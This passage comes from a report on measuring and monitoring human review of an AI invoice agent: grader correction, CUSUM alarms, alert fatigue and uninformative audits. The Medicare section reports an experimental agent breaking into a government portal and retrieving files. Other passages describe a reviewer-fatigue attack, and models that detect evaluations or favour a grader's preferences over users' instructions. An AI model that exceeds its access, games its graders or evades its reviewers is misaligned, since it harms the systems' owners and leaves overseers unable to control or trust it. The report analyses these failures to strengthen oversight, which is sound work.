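The estimate improves less than the number of errors found, because a single error among the ordinary payments still adds 18 to the estimated total. A split of about 70 and 130 would give a slightly better estimate but find fewer errors. Ameur and colleagues derive the general rule, which is to check groups with less certain outcomes more often while keeping the chance of a check at or above a fixed minimum. In their simulation, checking everything at the same rate gave only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation,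 so complicated schemes may not be worth the trouble unless errors are concentrated.

The minimum matters because the company can misjudge which payments are risky. Payment 48213 was for €8,640 to a supplier the company knew, so it belonged to the ordinary group. A company that re-checked only high-risk payments would have missed it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would give auditors a lot of discretion over what to examine, but recommends selecting some of the work at random or by stratified sampling so that auditors can follow trends.

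### Combining grades with human labels

An automated grader has already scored all 1,988 approved payments, while people can re-check only a tenth of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of data. The method takes the average of the many machine predictions and corrects it by the average mistake those predictions make in the human-labelled sample:

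θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

θ̂ is the estimated share of approved payments that are wrong. The first sum runs over the N payments that have only a grade, and the second over the n payments that a person has re-checked. f is 1 if the grader flags the payment and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 if the re-check finds the payment wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the grader flags 2.4% of the payments that nobody re-checked. In the sample of 200 that someone re-checked, it flags five (2.5%), but only one of the 200 is actually wrong (0.5%). The grader overstates the error rate in the sample by 2 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 2.4% − 2% = 0.4%, or about 8 escaped errors a week.

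Unlike the correction by sensitivity and specificity, this method doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's two error rates, but the re-checked payments must be representative of the rest, which random sampling ensures. The idea is older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that for an average, the formula is the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, uses a similar method in which people do both the grading and the re-checking. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review a sample of their own decisions, federal staff re-review some of those cases, and a regression combines the two sets of results.

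How much the grades help depends on the width of the resulting interval:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

Using only the human labels gives the simpler margin 1.96 × √(variance of y / n). The grades narrow this margin only if the grader's mistakes vary less than the errors themselves, and by enough to make up for the extra term. This is hard to achieve when errors are rare. With the sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 98% assumed earlier, the grader misjudges about 43 approved payments a week, while only 12 are wrong. The margin is about 2.1 percentage points with the grades and about 1.1 without them, so the company would do better to ignore its grader than to use this formula. If specificity were 99.9%, the grader would misjudge about six payments a week, and the margin with the grades would shrink to about 0.8 points.

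*PPI++* (2023) reduces this danger by multiplying the grades by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the grader. In the invoice example, the best weight is about 0.16, which narrows the interval by only about 6%. Because the weight has to be estimated, PPI++ can still do worse than human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that this happens when the correlation between grades and labels is too low for the sample size. For normally distributed data, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the threshold as 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.07 for 200 labels. The invoice grader's correlation of about 0.34 is well above that, but yes-or-no errors aren't normally distributed, and a correlation estimated from a sample with only one or two errors is unreliable.

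For rare errors, the grader is more useful for choosing which payments to re-check. It flags about 48 approved payments a week. The company can re-check all of these and draw the other 152 at random from the 1,940 that the grader didn't flag. The table compares this with the other uses of 200 re-checks. The standard error is roughly how far the estimated weekly number of escaped errors typically is from the true number, 12.

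| Use of 200 re-checks | Escaped errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 high-risk, 100 others | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| All at random, with prediction-powered inference | 1.2 | 19.5 |
| All at random, with PPI++ at the best weight | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| All 48 flagged, 152 others | 8.7 | 6.5 |

The last row is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the grader catches 70% of the errors the reviewer missed, and those may be the hard ones. But the estimate stays valid even if the grader is poor, as long as the company weights the two groups correctly. Ameur and colleagues recommend randomised human checks as the default because their validity likewise depends on a sampling design that the company controls. In their test with four partly simulated agents, correcting every agent's results with the same grader error rates never ranked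 the agents correctly in 250 attempts, and was off by up to 24.5 percentage points. With random human checks, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same payments independently provide another way to estimate the errors that nobody found. Suppose the first reviewer finds 8 of one week's errors. A second reviewer goes through all 2,000 payments without seeing the first one's decisions and finds 10, of which 4 are among the first reviewer's 8. Then

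total errors = 8 × 10 / 4 = 20

The first reviewer caught 4 of the 10 errors the second reviewer found, which suggests a catch rate of 40%. If the 8 errors the first reviewer found are 40% of the total, the total is 20. Together the two reviewers found 14 different errors, so they missed about 6. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch are already marked.

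The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. With three shared errors instead of four, it would be about 27, and with five, 16. The company should therefore add up the counts from several weeks before dividing. This is a lot of work, since each week adds 2,000 reviews, but a smaller sample of 200 payments would contain only about two errors.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the first reviewer catches the second reviewer's finds as often as any other error. In practice some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose there are really 30 errors:

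| | Number | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10 | 6 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 3.6 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 0.4 |
| Total | 30 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

The company sees the same 8, 10 and 4 as before and calculates 20 errors, a third too few. It also believes that the first reviewer catches 40% of errors, when the real figure is 27%. Both reviewers look more thorough than they are because the errors they both found are almost all easy ones. The calculation also leaves out any error that neither could find because the screen doesn't show the evidence. The result is therefore best read as a minimum.

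Calculating separately for each type of error helps, if the types separate the easy errors from the hard ones. So does giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as bank statements instead of the approval screen, because the two are then less likely to miss the same things. (If the second reviewer concentrates on exactly what the first overlooks, the overlap becomes too small and the estimate too high.)

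The calculation also requires someone to confirm each reported error. Ameur and colleagues show that two graders' unconfirmed verdicts generally aren't enough to work out an error rate. Three graders' verdicts can be enough, but only if their mistakes are independent for payments of the same kind. In the researchers' simulation, the average error of the three-grader estimate rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' mistakes became more alike. An estimate that used human checks of a random 10% stayed within about 1 point.

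### Complaints, reversals and losses

Some escaped errors are discovered without a re-check, when a supplier complains, a bank returns a payment or the finance department reverses one. These reports can concern any approved payment, not only those in a sample. If suppliers report two thirds of escaped errors within twelve weeks, the company learns of 8 of each week's 12 in that time, far more than it would find by re-checking 200 approved payments at random.

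Confirmed reports set a lower limit on the number of escaped errors, and a re-check that finds no errors sets an upper limit. If the company re-checks 200 of a week's payments and finds no errors, and suppliers later report 8 errors from that week, then between 8 and about 30 errors escaped. The company has to wait twelve weeks for the lower limit, so combining the two is better for judging past weeks than for noticing a new problem.

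To find out how many errors go unreported, the company can re-check a random sample of payments that are twelve weeks old. If the sample contains 15 wrong payments and suppliers had reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is about two thirds, so the company can estimate that 8 reports correspond to 12 errors. Finding 15 wrong payments takes about 2,500 re-checks, so the company would do this only occasionally. Suppliers are less likely to report duplicate payments than missing ones, so if the agent starts making more duplicates, an estimate based on the average rate will be too low.

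Breast screening has a similar delayed measure. Cooper and colleagues counted cancers that appeared within three years among women whom the readers had not recalled. They had to treat women without follow-up data as healthy, so the count may leave out some missed cancers. It may also include cancers that developed only after the screening. Similarly, a supplier may complain about a payment that the agent got right but the bank delayed, so someone has to investigate each report before counting it as an escaped error.

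The amount of money lost is a poor measure of how many errors the reviewer catches. Annual losses can swing widely while the catch rate stays the same, because one misdirected payment of €50,000 costs more than a year of small rounding mistakes and may be the only such payment that year. Net losses also fall when the company gets better at recovering duplicate payments, even if just as many errors get past the reviewer. The company should therefore record the original and recovered amounts separately.

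## Setting alarms and deciding the response

The invoice company gets new figures every week from planted errors, automated grades, re-checks and complaints, and all of these figures vary by chance. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors one week and 13 the next, a manager has to decide whether to react. A reviewer whose underlying catch rate stayed at 80% would catch 13 or fewer in about one week in 12. A sensible decision is easier if the company has already chosen how large a change triggers an alarm and what happens next.

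### Why repeated tests give false alarms

The usual 5% risk of a false alarm in a significance test applies to a single test, and the risk grows as the test is repeated. Suppose the company raises an alarm whenever the reviewer catches 12 or fewer of the week's 20 planted errors. If the reviewer's catch rate is still 80%, this happens in about 3% of weeks, but the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of weekly tests is about 82%.

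The simulation by Ameur and colleagues showed that pooling all the results so far and retesting after each new one has the same problem.

The company could set a stricter limit of 11 catches. False alarms would then come about once in 100 weeks, but each week's test would still ignore earlier weeks. A reviewer who caught 13 of 20 for five weeks in a row would catch 65 of 100 without ever triggering an alarm. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% would have a total that low less than once in a thousand times.

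### A cumulative-sum chart on planted errors

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart accumulates evidence in a running score. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud in Sparse Rating* (2026) traces the version for yes-or-no outcomes to industrial quality control and names surgery as its first major field application. Researchers used it to track whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable baseline.

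The invoice company first chooses a baseline catch rate, here 80%, and a feared rate, here 60%. The score starts at zero and changes after each planted error:

- If the reviewer misses it, add 0.693. A miss is twice as likely at the feared rate (40%) as at the baseline (20%), and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.
- If the reviewer catches it, subtract 0.288. A catch is 0.75 times as likely at the feared rate, and the logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288.
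- If the score would fall below zero, set it to zero.
- If the score reaches 5, raise the alarm.

Nine results might look like this:

| Planted error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | caught | missed | caught | caught | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.79 |

Eight misses in a row would take the score from zero past 5. The floor at zero stops a reviewer from building up credit. Without it, the score would average about −9 after 100 planted errors at the normal catch rate, and if the catch rate then fell, the score would take nearly 90 extra items to return to zero.

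A standard approximation gives the average time to an alarm. At the baseline, the score would change by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.288 = −0.0915 per item without the floor. At the feared rate, it rises by 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 = 0.105. With an alarm limit of h,

items between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0915

items to detection ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / 0.105

With the alarm limit h set to 5, the company can expect a false alarm about every 1,560 planted errors and can expect to detect a fall to 60% after about 38. At 20 planted errors a week, that means a false alarm every 78 weeks and detection in about 2 weeks. Lowering the limit to 4 would detect the fall about 9 planted errors, or half a week, sooner, but would bring a false alarm every 27 weeks.

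The same approximation shows how the chart responds to other catch rates:

| True catch rate | Planted errors until an alarm, on average | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1,560 | 78 weeks |
| 75% | about 310 | 16 weeks |
| 70% | about 110 | 5–6 weeks |
| 60% | about 38 | 2 weeks |
| 40% | about 16 | under a week |

The second row shows the risk of relying on a poorly estimated baseline. An estimate of 80% from 80 planted errors has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. If the true rate was 75% all along, the chart will raise an alarm every few months even though nothing has changed. The company should collect a few hundred results before it relies on the chart, or use a method designed for an unknown starting rate. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) covers this case.

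That paper also explains that the company generally can't hit a target false-alarm interval exactly, because the score moves in jumps. The approximation ignores these jumps, and a closer calculation gives roughly 2,400 items between false alarms and 42 before detection. The error is harmless here, but a company that changes the limit or the rates should check the new figures by simulation.

A change in the mix of planted errors can also set off the alarm. If the company plants harder errors in May, the reviewer will miss more of them even if their checking is as good as before. Hospitals have the same problem when sicker patients arrive. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted chart, which gives each patient their own expected probability of a bad outcome. For an invoice error that the reviewer normally misses 60% of the time, the equivalent adjustment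 swaps the sizes of the two steps, so a miss adds only 0.288 and a catch subtracts 0.693.

If four people share the queue, the company can keep a chart for each person. Each chart then receives only five results a week, so the total number of false alarms stays the same, but detecting one person's decline takes nearly eight weeks.

### When an anytime-valid test is better

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, however well the reviewer works. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of *ever* raising one, no matter how often someone checks the results.

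The company can build such a test from the same two rates. The test starts with the number 1, doubles it after each miss and multiplies it by 0.75 after each catch. At a catch rate of 80%, the number stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. In that case, by a standard theorem, the chance of the number ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the catch rate is really 60%, the number takes about 30 planted errors to reach 20.

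This suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether the reviewer has caught fewer errors since Monday's redesign of the screen. The manager can check the number after every result and stop as soon as the answer is clear. It works poorly for indefinite monitoring because the number has no lower limit. After 1,000 planted errors caught at the normal rate, the number would be so small that, if the catch rate then fell to 60%, it would take more than 800 further planted errors to bring the number back to 1.

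### False flags use up attention

An alarm about the catch rate may come once a year, but an automated grader raises flags every day. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, it flags 54 of the week's 2,000 payments at an error rate of 1%, and only 14 of those flags are real. Its precision, the share of flags that are real, is 26%. Precision falls as the agent improves, even though the grader hasn't changed:

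| Agent's error rate | Real flags per week | False flags per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 38 | 65% |
| 1% | 14 | about 40 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1–2 | about 40 | 3% |

If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, 54 flags take nine hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, the company would spend nearly seven hours to find one or two wrong payments, and the investigator would be right to expect almost every flag to be false.

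*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million patient monitor alarms in five hospital intensive care units over 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

That study counted the alarms staff faced but didn't measure how they responded. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, and clinicians may have good reasons to decline reminders for the patients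 who trigger many of them. Still, the finding on repeats suggests that the invoice company could easily improve its alarms by raising one flag for a supplier with a suspicious account instead of one for each of its invoices.

The company can also raise the grader's limit for flagging an error. If a higher limit raised specificity to 99.5% and lowered sensitivity to 50%, the grader would raise about 20 flags a week, half of them real errors. It would also miss four more errors a week, so the change is worthwhile only if people investigate 20 flags much better than they investigate 54. Alternatively, reviewers can rank the flags by the money at risk and work down the list for a fixed number of hours, so that the company doesn't have to choose one limit for both a €50 payment and a €50,000 one.

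### A reviewer with limited capacity

A company that has doubts about an agent might send more of its actions to a person for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how this could make things worse. The model uses 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult, and 83 of them were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a reviewer, who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%.

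With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending the best share, 64%, lets through 42%. With a capacity of 50, sending every action lets through 39%, and sending the best share, 72%, lets through 22%. If the guard sends less than the best share, too many dangerous actions run without review, and if it sends more, routine actions tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive.

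Turan states that this result comes from a model, not a human study. In any model where reviewing tires people quickly enough, the best review rate is below 100%. The modelled reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break, and nobody has measured how quickly people tire when they review agents' actions. In Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, there were fewer blocks late in a session, which is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish the shape of the fatigue curve.

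Turan also models an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100. A fraudster could try this on the invoice company by sending dozens of odd but genuine invoices before the false one.

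Turan excludes tasks where somebody can eventually establish the truth, such as detecting bank fraud, because a company can then measure the guard and the reviewer directly and rely on whichever is better. A company can eventually confirm most invoice errors too. The reviewer's attention is still limited, but the company can measure how it declines instead of assuming a fatigue curve. It can compare the catch rate for errors planted among the day's first 100 payments with the rate for those planted after 300, and set the daily workload accordingly.

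The problem may get worse when many agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists failures in such systems, including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene.

### Confirming an alarm and finding its cause

Many alarms will be false even with a well-designed chart. If real declines happen once every three years and false alarms once every 78 weeks (a year and a half), about two alarms in three are false. The first response to an alarm should therefore usually be to check with new data whether the decline is real.

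The company could keep 40 planted errors in reserve and add them to the queue over two days after an alarm. It might treat the decline as confirmed if the reviewer catches 28 or fewer. A reviewer who still catches 80% of errors would catch 28 or fewer about 9% of the time, and one who has fallen to 60% would do so about 93% of the time. The results that triggered the alarm shouldn't count toward this total, because they were singled out for being bad.

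When a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse, the company should protect itself before confirming that the alarm is real. It can hold payments to changed bank accounts during those two days. If the alarm is false, the company pays a few suppliers slightly late.

Finding the cause takes longer, but some comparisons are quick:

| Comparison | Likely cause if there is a clear difference |
|---|---|
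| Errors planted in the morning and late afternoon | Fatigue |
| Catch rate before and after a change of screen | The new screen |
| The same kind of invoice with and without the agent's "account verified" | Automation bias |
| Unaided work now and a year ago | Loss of skill |
| Sensitivity (d′) unchanged, but fewer false rejections | Reluctance to reject |

These tests follow from the definitions of the causes. Nobody seems to have evaluated them as a procedure for people who review agents. Several causes may also be present at once.

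### Choosing a remedy

Narrowing what the agent may do is the most direct protection, because it works whatever has happened to the reviewer. The invoice company could stop the agent from proposing payments to new accounts and have someone process those by hand. A company that lets its agent pay small invoices without review could lower the limit from €500 to €100. But this sends more payments to the reviewer whose checking has just declined, so it is safe only with extra staff or fewer payments.

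A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each catches 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64%. In the earlier example with 20 hard errors and 10 easy ones, two reviewers found only 14 of 30, or 47%. The chest X-ray study supports extra readings, but automation bias affects teams too, so a second person looking at the same misleading screen may add little.

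Rest and rotation suit a reviewer whose catch rate falls during the day. The vigilance studies and the work on airport screeners support this, but they are weaker evidence for any particular break schedule in an invoice department. Rotation can also leave everybody with too little practice to recognise an unusual invoice.

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the idea behind practice without AI in a flight simulation. Participants monitored an automated engine display, and all groups detected few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

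The experiment measured attention over 90 minutes, so it doesn't show that occasional manual work preserves skill for years. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to worry about skill loss but didn't test a remedy. Still, processing 20 invoices a week without seeing the agent's proposals would take the invoice reviewer little effort, and it would also show how well the reviewer works unaided.

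### Restoring the agent's permissions

The company should write down what evidence it needs to lift a restriction. Otherwise it will probably restore the agent's permissions when the backlog becomes inconvenient, or keep a restriction for years because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it.

If the alarm concerned the reviewer, the company can run the anytime-valid test in reverse to check whether the reviewer's catch rate has recovered. The company starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 4/3 after each catch and halves it after each miss. If the catch rate is still 60% or lower, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A reviewer who has returned to 80% will need about 35 planted errors on average to reach 20, which takes less than two weeks.

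If the agent got worse, the company needs evidence that the agent's error rate has fallen, as well as evidence that the reviewer has recovered. By the rule of three, 60 randomly chosen proposals without an error rule out an error rate above 5% with about 95% confidence. But an agent with an error rate of 1% would pass this test only 55% of the time. Allowing up to one error in 95 proposals gives about the same protection, and the same agent would pass about 75% of the time.

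The company can restore permissions in stages, starting with small payments to known suppliers. When it does, it should restart the chart at zero and keep the old results, since the next decline may have the same cause.

### Time to detection, decision and correction

The harm from a decline in oversight depends partly on how long each stage of the response takes. Time to detection runs from the start of the problem until the company knows about it. Time to decision runs from then until someone with the authority to act chooses a response. Time to correction runs from the decision until the response works.

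After the bad update in the invoice example, 60 errors escape each week instead of 12. Suppose the company notices after one week, waits three weeks for a management meeting to decide what to do, and needs another week to restore the old version. By then, 240 extra errors have escaped. Halving the time to detection would have prevented 24 of them, but deciding within a day would have prevented about 137. This company would therefore gain much more from letting a manager act alone than from detecting the problem sooner.

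### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long these stages can take even at a leading AI company. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, relayed in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures, then found a way to reach non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. There it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

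This was unauthorised access during a company's own testing, and no reviewer had approved it, so it says nothing about catch rates. But the dates are unusually well documented. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs them from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June: the agent enters the portal | By 12 August: OpenAI's security team records the incident | up to 54 days |
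| Decision to notify | 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | at least 29 days |
| Correction | 10 September | 15 September: the agency takes the portal offline | 5 days |

No live alarm detected the Medicare access. OpenAI found it in a review of old activity, which it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI flagged material for people to examine. Without the Hugging Face incident, the access might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

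The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But the extra weeks didn't produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

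OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Likewise, if the invoice company suspects that a payment went to a fraudster, it should tell the bank that day and send the details when it has them.

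The agency also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and they first saw the message nearly 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident only on 19 September. An invoice company that sends its alarms to a shared mailbox risks the same delay. Each alarm should go to a named person with a deputy, and if neither answers within a set time, the riskiest payments should stop automatically.

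OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Kwon said that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact, and that this allowed it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports this testimony but does not specify whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery. If they ran from the discovery, the figure shows that OpenAI was faster to decide on notifying the state, but not that it detected the access faster.

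Governments and companies also disagree about how much to check before reporting an incident. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters in October that some people want a deep analysis while others want to know at once. He promised that the company would alert those affected immediately once it was confident about an incident. He did not commit to a deadline, so the company could investigate for a long time before alerting them.

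On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. These include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Companies will have to report immediately when a model goes out of control. Infobae points out that the announcement doesn't set deadlines or define when a model counts as out of control. Unless the law does both, a company could still spend a month validating an incident and then claim to have reported it immediately.

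## How monitoring becomes an uninformative routine

By its third year, the invoice company might have a test suite, an automated grader, planted errors, weekly re-checks and a chart with an alarm limit. All of these could run on schedule and show good results while the reviewer missed most of the agent's errors. Monitoring can become less informative in several known ways, and most of them don't disrupt the schedule or show up on the dashboard.

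### A test of information

A check is informative if its result would probably have been different had something been wrong. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that oversight has degraded, which here means that the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 40%. If a check then finds no problem, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance:

chance of degraded oversight after a pass = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × h)

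where p is the chance before the check, d the share of degraded systems that pass it, and h the share of healthy systems that pass it.

A paperwork audit might check whether every approval has a name and a time. If 99% of healthy systems and 95% of degraded ones pass, a pass lowers the chance that a system is degraded only from 20% to 19%. In a covert exercise, a colleague sends in fake invoices. If 90% of healthy systems and 10% of degraded ones pass, a pass lowers the same 20% chance to under 3%. The table adds two checks from the invoice example, assuming the agent has a 1% error rate.

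| Check | Healthy systems that pass | Degraded systems that pass | Chance of degraded oversight after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork audit | 99% | 95% | 19% | 56% |
| 200 random re-checks find no error | 65% | 28% | about 10% | 34% |
| Covert exercise with fake invoices | 90% | 10% | under 3% | 69% |
| Reviewer catches at least 13 of 20 planted errors | 97% | 2% | about 0.5% | 88% |

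A failed paperwork audit would be a real warning, but fewer than 2% of these audits fail. It would take more than 50 passes to provide as much evidence of careful reviewing as a single pass in the covert exercise, even if the audits were independent of each other. They aren't, because an audit that misses careless reviewing one week will miss it the next week for the same reason.

The pass rates for the audit and the covert exercise are invented, and companies seldom know their own. A company can still ask someone to estimate a new check's pass rates before starting it. If nobody can describe how a degraded system would fail the check, the check probably isn't worth running.

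### Probative blindness and audit ritual

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people confidence out of proportion to what the activities reveal about real problems. They looked for it in the run-up to four disasters or near-disasters: battery failures on two Boeing 787s in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010.

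For each case, they listed the safety activities mentioned in official reports and other documents. They then removed activities that nobody had carried out, that had alerted people to the danger without leading to an effective response, that nobody had expected to reveal problems, or that were unrelated to the accident. The remaining activities were expected to be informative but left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged.

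The Boeing case shows how several layers of review can rest on one weak test. The battery maker drove a nail through one cell and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit wouldn't spread to other cells. The safety assessment then put the rate of cells venting with smoke at less than one per ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. Boeing and the US aviation regulator had both reviewed the analysis and missed the faulty assumption. On Deepwater Horizon, the blowout preventer was meant to seal the well in an emergency. Its control system had its own 472-page risk assessment, but the analysis of the preventer did not consider the buckled pipe that eventually stopped the preventer from working.

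These cases show that probative blindness happens, but not how often. Rae and Alexander studied only organisations that had accidents, and safe organisations may do just as many uninformative checks. They also took the accident reports' causal claims at face value and assumed people acted reasonably on what they believed. The second assumption matters for Columbia because some of the official report's language suggests managers knowingly accepted the risk.

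Their criterion of unchanged belief also seems too broad, because a good check on a healthy system changes beliefs very little. If the chance of degraded oversight is already 1%, a pass in the covert exercise lowers it to 0.1%, and a manager would hardly notice. The better criterion is whether a bad result was possible and would have changed someone's mind. Rae and Alexander acknowledge that their mechanisms are visible only in hindsight, so a company can't use their list to spot uninformative checks as they happen.

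*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, offers an explanation of why organisations keep doing such checks. Power describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own controls, and the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit. The audit reassures outsiders whether or not the work is good. Such an auditor would confirm that the invoice company's policy requires an approval and that payment 48213 had one.

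Power interprets a broad social change and doesn't measure how many problems audits miss. Some audits are also more than comforting rituals. Medicare's auditors examine a random sample of actual claims and report billions of dollars in improper payments every year. Power's argument applies best where nobody checks the work that the controls are supposed to cover.

### Tests that everyone passes

The maker of the Boeing batteries also CT-scanned each finished battery for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected less than 1%. After the fires, US investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either kind of defect. They found many such defects when they took apart batteries that had been in service. The low rejection rate was equally consistent with excellent batteries, but scanning a battery with a deliberately made wrinkle would have exposed the problem.

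A sensitive check can also miss a problem if it was designed to find a different one. In the Australian insulation programme, auditors inspected less than 1% of installations until October 2009. They were looking for fraud and mostly examined paperwork. The paperwork could have been perfect even if the installer had fixed foil insulation with metal staples, which can conduct electricity.

The invoice company would have the same problem if its test suite no longer covered what the agent does, or if a rule compared only suppliers' names. It can test for this by changing one account number and seeing whether any check fails.

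### Planted errors that reviewers recognise

Planted errors are the most informative check in the table only while they look real. Suppose a reviewer who catches 40% of real errors learns to recognise half of the planted ones, perhaps because their invoice numbers are out of sequence. The reviewer then catches 70% of the planted errors, and the chance of passing by catching at least 13 of 20 rises from 2% to 77%. After a pass, the chance that oversight has degraded is still about 17%, instead of 0.5%.

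Screeners at the European airport found planted images more often than smuggled items. A gap like that should raise suspicion, although planted errors that are too easy would also produce it. An invoice company should compare its planted-error results with random re-checks every few months. It can also check whether reviewers reject planted payments unusually quickly.

Agents can recognise tests too. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions work by Apollo and OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A test suite can therefore become less informative even if nobody leaks the answers.

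### Measures that become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the law applies to the monitoring of reviewers' behaviour.

Suppose the invoice company learns that R3 approved the fraudulent payment after 12 seconds and introduces a minimum review time of 20 seconds. A reviewer can comply by opening a payment and waiting, without reading it, until the "approve" button becomes active. The average review time rises, but the catch rate stays at 40%. The company also loses a useful signal, because a four-second approval used to prove that nobody had opened the supplier's file. A chart of review times would show the waiting as a tall spike just above 20 seconds, for phone bills and 40-line orders alike.

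The best-documented case in the research on agents involves a change in the models rather than in their reviewers. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions over the course of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If a company used the same grader to measure the model, the score would improve as the behaviour got worse.

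As a precaution, the company can keep at least one measure out of everyone's targets, pay and training data. For example, it could measure how long each review takes and use that only to decide which approvals to re-check.

### Thresholds loosened after each false alarm

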